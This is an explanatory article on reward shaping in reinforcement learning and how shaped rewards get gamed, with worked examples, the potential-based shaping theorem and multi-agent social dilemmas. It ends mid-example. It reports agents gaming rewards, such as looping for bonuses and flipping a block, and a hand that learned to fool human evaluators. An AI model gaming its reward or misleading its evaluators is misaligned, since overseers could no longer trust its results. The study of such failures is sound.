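# Reward shaping for pro-social objectives in reinforcement learning, and how shaped rewards get gamed

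## What a shaped reward is and what it means to game one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earn high numerical rewards. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to the one that defines the job. Designers mostly do this to speed up learning, but some do it to change how the program treats others. They might add a bonus for helping or a penalty for causing harm, then train the program on the total. This can work, but a characteristic failure is that the program finds a way to raise the total without helping more or causing less harm. Researchers call this reward hacking, specification gaming, or simply gaming.

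### One robot and the vocabulary

In a simple example, a robot carries a parcel from a hospital's mail room to an office down the corridor. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*, and everything outside that program, including the robot's wheels, is the *environment*. The environment's *state* at each step includes which squares of the corridor the robot and a patient are on and whether the parcel has arrived. The agent picks an *action*, in this case a move to a neighbouring square, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. One run is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each situation, and learning means revising that rule.

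What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number no greater than one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward on the third move is worth 81% of the same reward on the first.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for the delivery and 0 for everything else. The short route takes three moves, and on the second the robot knocks against a patient as it squeezes past her. The long route takes five moves and goes round her. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route has a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ and the long one $0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.6$, so the best policy under this reward is to take the short route and knock against the patient. The learning algorithm is working correctly when it finds this policy, because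 the reward has no term for the patient.

### Adding a social term

Call the reward for the job itself the *task reward*, and call a reward or penalty for pro-social or ethical conduct the *social term*. The *shaped reward* is then

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = r_{\text{task}} + w \cdot r_{\text{social}}$$

where the *weight* $w$ sets how much the social term counts against the task reward.

In the hospital, let the social term be −1 on any move in which the robot knocks against someone, and 0 otherwise. With weight $w$ on this term, the short route now returns $8.1 - 0.9w$, while the long route still returns about 6.6. At $w = 1$ the short route returns 7.2, so the robot still takes it and knocks against someone, as before. The routes tie at a weight of about 1.71. At $w = 2$ the short route returns 6.3, so the robot takes the long one. The weight determines how much delay the robot will accept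 to avoid a knock, and a designer cannot set it sensibly without knowing the size of the task reward.

The penalty for knocking into patients is a slightly unusual use of shaping, because it is meant to change the best policy. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe shaping as a well-established way to improve the performance and learning speed of agents with a single objective. In that setting, the extra rewards guide the agent towards a fixed goal, and one version, the potential-based shaping of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

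Designers want such terms because most jobs come with obligations that the job's own measure of success leaves out. In a later edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* lists what one would want from an automated taxi driver: the right destination, low fuel use and a quick trip, but also few traffic violations, little disturbance to other drivers, passenger safety and comfort, and profit. The chapter points out that some of these goals conflict, so tradeoffs are unavoidable. A taxi trained on fares alone would have no incentive to obey traffic law except where breaking it reduced fares, and no incentive to let another car merge.

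Fairness gets left out because a return is a sum. Russell and Norvig note that two cleaning agents can achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by working energetically between long breaks. They also ask whether an economy in which everyone lives in moderate poverty is better than one in which some have plenty and others are very poor. If the totals match, a reward that counts only totals gives both the same score, so a designer who cares about the difference has to put it into the reward.

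### What gaming is

The standard example of gaming a reward is a vacuum cleaner. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, suggest measuring its performance by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, but warn in a footnote that some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the later edition, the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the example in terms of rewards. If the agent is rewarded for the action of cleaning up dirt, the optimal policy is to dump and clean up the same dirt repeatedly.

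The vacuum cleaner is a thought experiment, so the conclusion comes from reasoning about the reward, not from training an agent. Russell and Norvig suggest rewarding the state of the floor instead, for example with one point for each clean square at each time step. They draw the general rule that a reward should measure what one actually wants in the environment and leave open how the agent should achieve it.

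The same fault is easy to build into a social term. Suppose the hospital's designer drops the penalty for knocks and decides to encourage courtesy, with a bonus of +1 each time the robot backs away from a patient to give her room. The weight stays at 2. The robot can now roll up to the patient, back off, roll up again, and so on without end. Each round takes two moves and pays on the second, so the return is

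$$2 \times (0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \cdots) = \frac{1.8}{0.19} \approx 9.5$$

which beats the 8.1 for delivering the parcel by the short route. (Delivering after a few rounds of this comes out somewhere in between.) The parcel never arrives, and the patient has a machine lunging at her all day. The weight at which this starts to pay is again 1.71, and that is no accident. The considerate detour costs two extra moves and so does each round of the loop, so in this corridor any weight strong enough to buy the detour is also strong enough to pay for the loop.

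*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For shaped rewards, gaming can be defined a little more narrowly as raising the shaped reward in a way that does not serve the behaviour the designer wanted from it. This definition is informal because it depends on what the designer wanted. There is also a formal definition, which compares how two rewards rank the same policies.

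Trained agents also game rewards. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, in which an agent learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the course. It circled a lagoon instead, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Krakovna and colleagues call the points for targets a shaping reward, but OpenAI, which ran the experiment, reports that hitting targets is how the game itself awards points. On OpenAI's account, the agent gamed a task reward that its trainers had used as a stand-in for racing. The case is therefore good evidence that trained agents find such loops, but it doesn't show whether added shaping terms in particular lead to them.

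A second observed case shows how small the gap between the reward and the intended task can be. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward without stacking anything by flipping the red block over, so that its bottom face was on top. By 2020 the group had gathered around 60 examples of gaming from across the field.

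*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases by where the flaw lies. In some, the reward itself is wrong, and the agent earns it by means that the scoring rules allow. In others, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent finds a glitch or an omission in the environment that lets it skip the challenge. The hospital robot that lunges and retreats belongs to the first group. A robot that found a spot in the corridor where the contact sensor stopped working, and did all its barging there, would belong to the second. The two kinds of flaw need different repairs, since the designer of the lunging robot has to change which behavior is rewarded, while the designer of the other has to fix the environment. The boundary is fuzzy, as *AI Finds A Way* notes, because the reward and the environment define the task together.

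An agent can game a reward without ill will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the problem to the one economists study between employers and employees, the subject of Kerr's 1975 paper "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Incentives for employees misfire partly because employees have desires of their own. With an artificial agent, in their view, the mismatch between what the designer wants and what the agent pursues comes entirely from what the designer knows and the agent does not, because anyone who could write down the correct reward could program it in. Krakovna and colleagues likewise blame the task specification and not the learning algorithm, which is working as designed.

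### Two failures that look like gaming

A robot that bumps into patients may have failed to learn rather than gamed its reward. If it is rewarded only for delivery, an untrained robot can wander the corridor for a very long time without reaching the office, and until it gets there it has no reward to learn from. This failure shows up as a low shaped return, whereas an agent that games its reward gets a high shaped return, often higher than the designer thought possible, while behaving in ways the designer did not want.

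The robot may also behave well in training and then fail in a situation unlike any it trained on. Suppose the office was always at the east end of the corridor in training, and the robot delivered every parcel without disturbing anyone. In a building where the office is at the west end, the robot still goes east. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes work on this problem, in which deployed agents pursue goals at odds with those the training objective encoded, from work on reward hacking, in which a proxy reward differs from the true one. Even a flawless reward would not stop the robot from going east, but training in more varied corridors might.

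The training record is the place to look for gaming. If the agent already behaves badly during training while earning a high shaped return, the problem is in the reward.

The categories overlap, though. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, which leaves the poorer one closer to what the designer intended. A robot that has not yet discovered the lunging trick looks courteous, and its designer may credit the social term when the robot has just not learned enough to exploit the reward. A more capable agent trained on the same reward can then find the trick. Gaming also happens outside training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines language models that exploit flaws in a task description during deployment, in eight settings, five of which involve no coding, and suggests that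 such behaviour may often arise from reward hacking in training.

### Why social terms are easy to game

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Proxies are common in task rewards too, as the boat race showed. According to OpenAI's post, designers often use "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because what they want is hard to capture exactly. But for some tasks the reward can directly measure what the designer wants, such as checkmate in chess or a parcel delivered to the right desk.

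This is rarely possible for kindness, harm or fairness. The hospital robot's designer wants patients to come to no harm, but the robot has only a contact sensor. If a patient stumbles backwards into a wall to avoid the robot, the sensor registers no contact and the penalty is zero. To measure kindness, the designer might count how often the robot gives way, or use ratings that patients tap into a screen. To measure fairness, the designer might compare delivery counts, but a robot can equalise those between two wards by delivering one ward's parcels late. In each case, the agent can improve the measurement without improving what the designer cares about, or while making it worse.

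Russell and Norvig already noted in their 1995 footnote that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder than weighing the dirt. A designer can still measure the cleanliness of a floor, and can follow their later rule about measuring what one wants in the environment by counting clean squares. It is much less clear what a designer would count to find out whether a patient felt respected.

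Rewards based on human judgment can also be gamed. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent trained from human feedback to grasp an object with a simulated hand. It learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, so that evaluators believed it had a grip. A view from the side would have shown the gap. They also give a hypothetical example closer to a pro-social objective, in which a traffic system is rewarded for user satisfaction. The system could increase its reward by giving users useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Similarly, if a reward term for kindness depends on how people say they feel, an agent could increase it by treating them well or by lowering their expectations.

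## Deciding whether the added term should change the agent's goal

Before adding a term to the task reward, a designer has to ask whether the best policy under the task reward alone would already produce good behavior. If it would, the added term only needs to help the agent find that policy. If it would not, as with the hospital robot that knocks into a patient to save two moves, the added term has to change which policy is best.

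A theorem from 1999 tells the designer which terms can do which job.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives, on top of the task reward,

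$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a topography laid over the states. The agent earns something for going uphill and pays for coming down. Under the theorem, any policy that is best with $F$ added is also best without it, and the reverse, whatever potentials the designer picks.

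This works because the payments cancel. Take an episode of three moves, through states $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The discounted sum of the extra payments is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The second contributes $+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third $-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. Everything in the middle disappears, which leaves $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For an episode of $N$ moves, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general form:

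$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G_{\text{task}} + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because the episode starts before it has done anything. If the final state has a potential of zero, the middle term is zero. In a task that never ends, the middle term shrinks towards zero with $\gamma^N$, provided that $\gamma$ is below one and the potentials are bounded. Either way, every policy loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking doesn't change. Toryn Klassen points out in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that because the shift is the same for all policies, not just the best ones, a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original.

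The proof in Klassen's lecture uses *Q-values* instead of whole episodes. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterward. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from the Q-value of every action in every state $s$ gives numbers that satisfy the equation defining the Q-values of the shaped task. The subtraction lowers the Q-values of all actions in a given state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

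The theorem requires the discount in $F$ to match the one the agent learns with, though Parr (2024) remarks in *Shaping* that practitioners sometimes skip this condition. When $\gamma = 1$, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state with no further rewards, and that this state has a potential of zero.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any added term without the potential-based form may make a worse policy look best "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, state the equivalent result for games with several players, where such a term may change the solution for some environment and task reward. Both results concern terms that must be safe in every task, so a term of another form can still be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance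 in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, which is larger than the set that preserves them in all tasks.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

The theorem explained two bugs that were already familiar in 1999. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward while heading towards the goal and was not punished while heading back.

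(Retellings of this case vary. Parr has the designers paying for balance, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) has the agent earning its reward for moving near the goal. The description above follows Randløv and Alstrøm's own words, as Klassen quotes them.)

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward now gives +2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. If the designer instead assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a move back loses the 3 that the move forward gained, and the round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping.

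In the other bug, a soccer-playing robot gets an added reward for touching the ball. It learns to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, citing Ng, Harada and Russell, reports this as something a robot learned, while the textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it only as something such an agent might learn.

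A better documented case appears in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), which describes agents trained to play a roller-skating ball game. The agents received a reward of 2 for each point scored and smaller rewards for passing checkpoints. The developers also wanted them to skate on the walls, so they added a reward of up to 0.003 for the ball carrier, depending on its height on the wall. Although one point scored was worth more than 650 of the largest wall rewards, the agents learned to collect the wall reward and stopped playing the match. The developers tried to encourage cooperation by rewarding the game's pass action, and report that this did not work either.

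### A courier and a piece of litter

These designers wanted the agent to reach a target, score or win, and they changed its goal by accident. Designers who add a pro-social term usually intend to change the goal, which is harder, and an invented example shows why.

A courier robot with a discount factor of 0.95 stands next to a piece of litter. Its moves are numbered from 0, and a reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $0.95^t$. If the robot ignores the litter, it delivers its parcel at step 3 and earns a reward of 10, for a return of $0.95^3 \times 10 \approx 8.57$. If it first puts the litter in an onboard bin, it delivers at step 4, and the return is 8.15. The designer would like the robot to pick up the litter, but under the task reward it won't, because doing so earns nothing and the delay lowers the return by 0.43.

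Suppose the designer pays 2 for each pickup. Picking up the litter at step 0 and then delivering is now worth $2 + 8.15 = 10.15$, comfortably more than ignoring it. But the robot can also pick the litter up, drop it, and pick it up again, for ever:

$$2 \times (1 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^4 + \cdots) = \frac{2}{1 - 0.9025} \approx 20.51$$

So the best policy never delivers the parcel, and the litter spends half its time on the floor.

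Knowing the theorem, the designer instead tries a potential that is 2 while the litter is off the ground and 0 while it is on the ground or once the episode is over. A pickup now earns a shaping reward of $0.95 \times 2 - 0 = 1.9$. A drop incurs a penalty of 2, which is also 1.9 after discounting because it comes one step later, so the loop earns nothing. Unfortunately, the shaping rewards for tidying and delivering also sum to zero after discounting. The robot gains 1.9 for the pickup, loses 0.1 on each of the three moves it makes with the litter on board, and loses 2 on the move that ends the episode. Tidying and delivering is therefore worth 8.15 again, against 8.57 for ignoring the litter, so the robot ignores it.

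Finally, the designer gives a reward of 2 at the moment of delivery if the litter is off the ground. Tidying and delivering is then worth $0.95^4 \times 12 \approx 9.77$, more than any alternative. Dropping the litter and picking it up again only delays the reward.

| Policy | Task reward alone | 2 per pickup | Potential of 2, zero at the end | 2 at delivery if the litter is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
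| Ignore the litter and deliver | **8.57** | 8.57 | **8.57** | 8.57 |
| Pick it up, then deliver | 8.15 | 10.15 | 8.15 | **9.77** |
| Pick up and drop for ever | 0 | **20.51** | 0 | 0 |

The potential fails here because, by the theorem, no potential-based term changes the best policy, so none can instil a value that the task reward lacks. The penalty for knocking into patients would also fail in this form. If the hospital robot's potential is −2 from the moment of a knock until the end of the episode, the robot is penalised when it hits the patient but recovers the full penalty, even after discounting, by the time it delivers the parcel.

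The pickup payment fails for a less general reason: it works only within a range of rates, which the designer can't find without knowing the length of the route, the discount and the value of a delivery. At any rate between about 0.43 and 0.88 per pickup, the robot would pick up the litter once and go on its way. Above that range it loops. Below it, the robot ignores the litter, which shows that a term of the wrong form can leave the best policy unchanged, as the converse allows. In the hospital corridor, where the designer paid the robot for backing away from a patient, no rate would have worked.

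Rewarding an event, such as picking up dirt, gives the agent a reason to make the event possible again, which is why the vacuum cleaner dumped its own dirt. Rewarding an outcome instead, such as the floor being clean when the reward is given, avoids this incentive because undoing and restoring the outcome adds no reward.

A reward for an outcome is still part of the goal, though, and the agent may pursue it for its own sake. With a reward of 2, the courier will accept up to three extra moves to get rid of the litter. If the designer raises the reward to 20 to be safe, the courier will accept up to 21, and the recipient will wait that much longer for the parcel. If the robot's sensor only checks the floor, sweeping the litter onto a window sill also earns the reward. The designer could make a clean floor a constraint instead, but that also changes what the agent is trying to do.

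Both kinds of term can go into one reward. The designer can add a bonus of 2 at delivery to make tidying worthwhile, and add the potential to give the robot an early signal that picking things up is worthwhile. The potential sums to zero over the episode, so tidying and delivering is still worth 9.77, and any incentive to game the reward must come from the delivery bonus.

### The last state of an episode

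The payment that worked in the courier example can also be derived from a potential, like the shaping term that failed. Suppose the designer sets the potential to $2/0.95 \approx 2.11$ in the final state if the litter is gone, and to zero everywhere else. The formula for $F$ then gives $0.95 \times 2.11 = 2$ on the last move and nothing before it, which is the payment at delivery. In the telescoped sum, this is the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which disappears only if the final potential is zero. The agent's actions determine which final state it reaches, so this term can change which policy is best.

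Grześ demonstrates the effect with two end states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. After shaping, entering the first state gives $100 + 10\gamma$ and entering the second gives $1000\gamma$, so the agent goes to the state with no reward whenever the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1. To prevent this, the potential of the final state has to be zero. Setting only the shaping reward on the last move to zero would not be enough, because the same difference in potentials could occur one step earlier.

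The courier's designer can use this gap in the theorem to put a value into the reward, by giving the final state a non-zero potential. A designer who only wants faster learning can easily change the goal by accident, because many training set-ups cut each episode off after a fixed number of steps. Grześ points out that the agent's state at the cutoff counts as a final state, even if the task could have gone on. If the software does not set the potential to zero there, a courier still holding the litter when time runs out keeps a bonus it was supposed to give back.

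### A potential as a first guess

A potential-based term cannot change the best policy, but it can affect learning in the same way as changing the agent's initial Q-values. Wiewiora shows this for agents that keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct the estimates after each move. He compares one agent that receives potential-based shaping with another that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to each of its estimates. Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections throughout learning. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state, as it does under nearly all common selection rules.

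The potential works like an initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience gradually overrides. Ideally, each state's potential equals the best return obtainable from it, because the agent then has nothing left to learn about the long term and can go by immediate shaped rewards. Designers can only approximate this. In one experiment in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an agent crosses a grid on which a move succeeds 80 percent of the time. The number of moves remaining is roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of that estimate. Ng and colleagues report that potentials built from distances and subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

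A poor potential can still do damage during learning. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. The theorem also concerns only which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that a given learner will reach it. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, tests two potential-based shaping methods with the same algorithm. One slightly destabilised learning and the algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy, while the other made learning more stable and led to the optimal policy.

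### Several objectives, several agents

A designer can also keep the task and the social objective as separate scores instead of adding them together. Usually no single policy is then best, and the designer has a Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one score without losing on another. For the courier, ignoring the litter and tidying up are both on the front, since one delivers sooner and the other leaves a cleaner floor. Mannion and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does not alter the true Pareto front, whether there is one agent or several. Shaping may help an agent discover the tidy policy, but the designer still has to choose between the two policies.

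With several agents, the counterpart of a best policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. Lu and colleagues independently proved the same result, allowing each agent its own potential, and also proved the converse, that only potential-based shaping guarantees this. But most games have more than one equilibrium, and shaping can influence which one the agents reach.

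Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one, where both agents must then pick the same action. Matching pays 10 and mismatching pays −10. Matching and playing safe are both equilibria, but mismatching is not, because the first agent could do better by playing safe. Over 100 repetitions of 100,000 episodes, agents without shaping reached the best outcome 72 percent of the time. With a potential that favoured matching, they reached it every time. With a potential that favoured mismatching, they never reached it, but they settled on the safe branch instead of learning to mismatch. The agents learned to mismatch only when they received a plain bonus of 30 for entering the mismatch state, without the potential-based form.

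The condition on final states also matters here. Grześ shows that if an episode of the same game ends after two moves and the mismatch state keeps a large enough potential, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium.

This gives potential-based shaping a modest pro-social use that it cannot have with a single agent. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) tests it in a repeated game in which each player cooperates or defects. Each player gets 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The paper derives its potential from Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and otherwise defects. Two copies of Pavlov form a cooperative equilibrium, so the potential favours an outcome that the game's own payoffs already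 support.

Against an ordinary learning agent, the shaped agent cooperated more dependably. At the 25th percentile of 1,000 runs, its average payoff was 2.25 per round, compared with 1.51 for an agent without shaping, although the median was almost the same (2.79 against 2.78). The result also depended on how fast each agent learned. When paired with a partner that always cooperates, the shaped agent learned to defect almost every time and averaged 3.97 out of a possible 4, the same as the agent without shaping.

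## Social terms built from other agents' rewards

When several agents learn side by side, each has its own task reward, so a designer can use those rewards to measure how well the other agents are doing, whereas the hospital robot's designer had only a contact sensor. In a simulated world where agents can gain only apples, another agent's apple count is about as direct a measure of its welfare as a designer could get. Social terms built from these measures still reward behaviour that nobody wanted, mostly because each term must combine several agents' rewards into one number.

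### Stag Hunt, Cleanup and Harvest

Most of the experiments take place in *social dilemmas*, situations in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) define these by three conditions. All agents do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors, and there is a temptation to defect. The temptation can be greed, if an agent does better by defecting against cooperators than by joining them, fear, if it does worse by cooperating among defectors than by defecting too, or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

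The Stag Hunt has only fear. Two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Foraging is safe, and hunting pays more if both players hunt, but the stag gores a player who hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, set the payoff for a joint hunt at 2 and for foraging at 1, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. If that payoff is −2, the table looks like this, with the row player's payoff first:

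| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to forage, but learning agents tend to end up foraging. A player who expects its partner to hunt with probability $p$ earns $2p - 2(1-p)$ on average by hunting and 1 by foraging, so it hunts only if $p$ is above 3/4. An untrained partner that picks at random hunts only about half the time. The player therefore forages, which makes its partner less likely to hunt, and both settle on foraging, the worse equilibrium.

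Hughes and colleagues use two larger games, in which five agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In *Cleanup*, a body of water fills with waste, and apples stop growing when there is too much of it, as there is at the start of every episode. An agent has to leave the apple field to clean, which earns nothing, while the agents who stay behind collect the apples. In *Harvest*, apples regrow faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. An empty spot has a 5 percent chance of growing an apple at each step if at least three remain within two squares, a 0.5 percent chance if one remains, and no chance if none remain. An agent gains by picking quickly, even though the group would gain if some apples were left unpicked. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

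### Sharing the reward

The simplest social term gives an agent a share in how the others do:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{group}}$$

The meaning of the weight $\lambda$ depends on whose rewards count as the group's. Peysakhovich and Lerer use only the partner's reward, so a weight of 0.5 values both players equally and a weight of 1 makes the agent selfless. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) typically uses the sum of everyone's rewards, including the agent's own, so valuing everyone equally requires a weight of 1.

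In the Stag Hunt above, a weight of 0.5 on the partner's reward raises the payoff for hunting alone from −2 to −0.5, because the partner's mushrooms now count. It also lowers the payoff for foraging while the partner gets gored from 1 to −0.5. The player now hunts if it believes the probability that its partner will hunt is above 3/8, half the earlier threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's weight always widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. They also prove that a high enough weight in just one player makes joint hunting the only stable outcome, except from starting points at the extremes.

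Their training runs partly supported this. With two players, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two, so a designer who controls one agent and cares only about its payoff may still do well to make it prosocial. With five players, the effect of one prosocial agent depended on who played with whom. It helped a great deal when it was the central agent and the other four played only with it, but it had little effect when everyone played with everyone. In another game, five players each chose how much effort to put in, and the lowest effort determined what they all received. They coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the return on effort was large.

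Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a selfish partner can easily exploit a prosocial agent in a true social dilemma, and that a weight close to 1 on the partner's payoff can lead to policies that are bad for both the agent and the total payoff. At a weight of 0.9, for example, an agent would give up 8 points so that its partner could gain 1, because it values the loss at 0.8 and the gain at 0.9. They mostly use weights of 0.5 or less, where an agent sacrifices its own payoff only if the total increases.

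Sharing rewards can also lead to the *lazy agent problem*, in which some agents become complacent. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) attributes it to agents being unable to tell how much they contributed to a joint reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one way this happens. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's exploration mostly interferes with it and lowers their shared reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls the problem a persistent challenge in teams of language models.

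In Cleanup, some agents neglect their own task of collecting apples and work only for the shared reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on their own reward plus a multiple of everyone else's. The best multiple in both games was 0.85, and collective reward rose as expected. But some agents in Cleanup never got an apple, and across all the settings they tried, the team found no solution worth more than 20 points in which every agent scored above zero.

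An invented example shows why an agent would accept this. Suppose two agents can take turns cleaning and collect 4 apples each, or one can clean full time while the other collects 10, because nobody wastes time walking back and forth. With a multiple of 0.85 on the other agent's apples, the full-time cleaner scores $0.85 \times 10 = 8.5$, against $4 + 0.85 \times 4 = 7.4$ for taking turns, so it prefers to clean full time and collect nothing. Below a multiple of 2/3, it would prefer to take turns.

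Whether this is gaming depends on what the designer wanted. The agents did raise the total, and some division of labour is sensible in a game where somebody has to clean. If the designer also wanted each agent to get something, the term was wrong, since a sum doesn't show how the reward is divided. Ivanov and colleagues likewise found that fully social agents may concentrate all the reward in one agent, while partly selfish agents do not make such sacrifices. In some cases the less social agents also produced more in total. Ivanov and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that keeps its passengers waiting at a crossroads indefinitely because letting everyone else through improves the average arrival time.

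### Envy and guilt

If the trouble with sharing is that it ignores distribution, a designer can penalise unequal distribution directly. Hughes and colleagues took a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to describe people. For agent $i$ in a group of $N$, it is

$$r_{\text{shaped},i} = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

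The middle term penalizes the agent in proportion to how far others are ahead of it, and the last term does the same for how far it is ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt. Their strongest results came with an envy weight $\alpha$ of 5 and a guilt weight $\beta$ of 0.05.

Agents collect apples at different moments, so the experiments compare running totals of recent reward that fade from step to step. The small guilt penalty therefore accumulates over many steps. If a total keeps 90 percent of its value at each step, one apple contributes $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$ over time, so a weight of 0.05 reduces the agent's reward by about half an apple for being one apple ahead.

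Guilt worked well in Cleanup. With five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned, and the group collected far more than ordinary learning agents did. Guilty agents clean because this grows apples for the others, which is the quickest way to stop being ahead. The penalty also arrives while the agent is ahead, so the agent does not have to work out the long-term consequences of leaving the waste alone. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. However, most of the group must have guilt, because agents without it can exploit those who clean.

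Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest one envious agent among five was enough to make the picking sustainable, because it fined agents that picked too fast. Using scores reported by Hughes and colleagues, Jaques and colleagues put collective reward under inequity aversion at 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues' own agents, with no social term, scored 89 and 485.

The behaviour that nobody wanted is *levelling down*. Suppose there are two agents, I have 2 and you have 8, and my envy weight is 5. You are 6 ahead, so my score is

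$$2 - 5 \times 6 = -28$$

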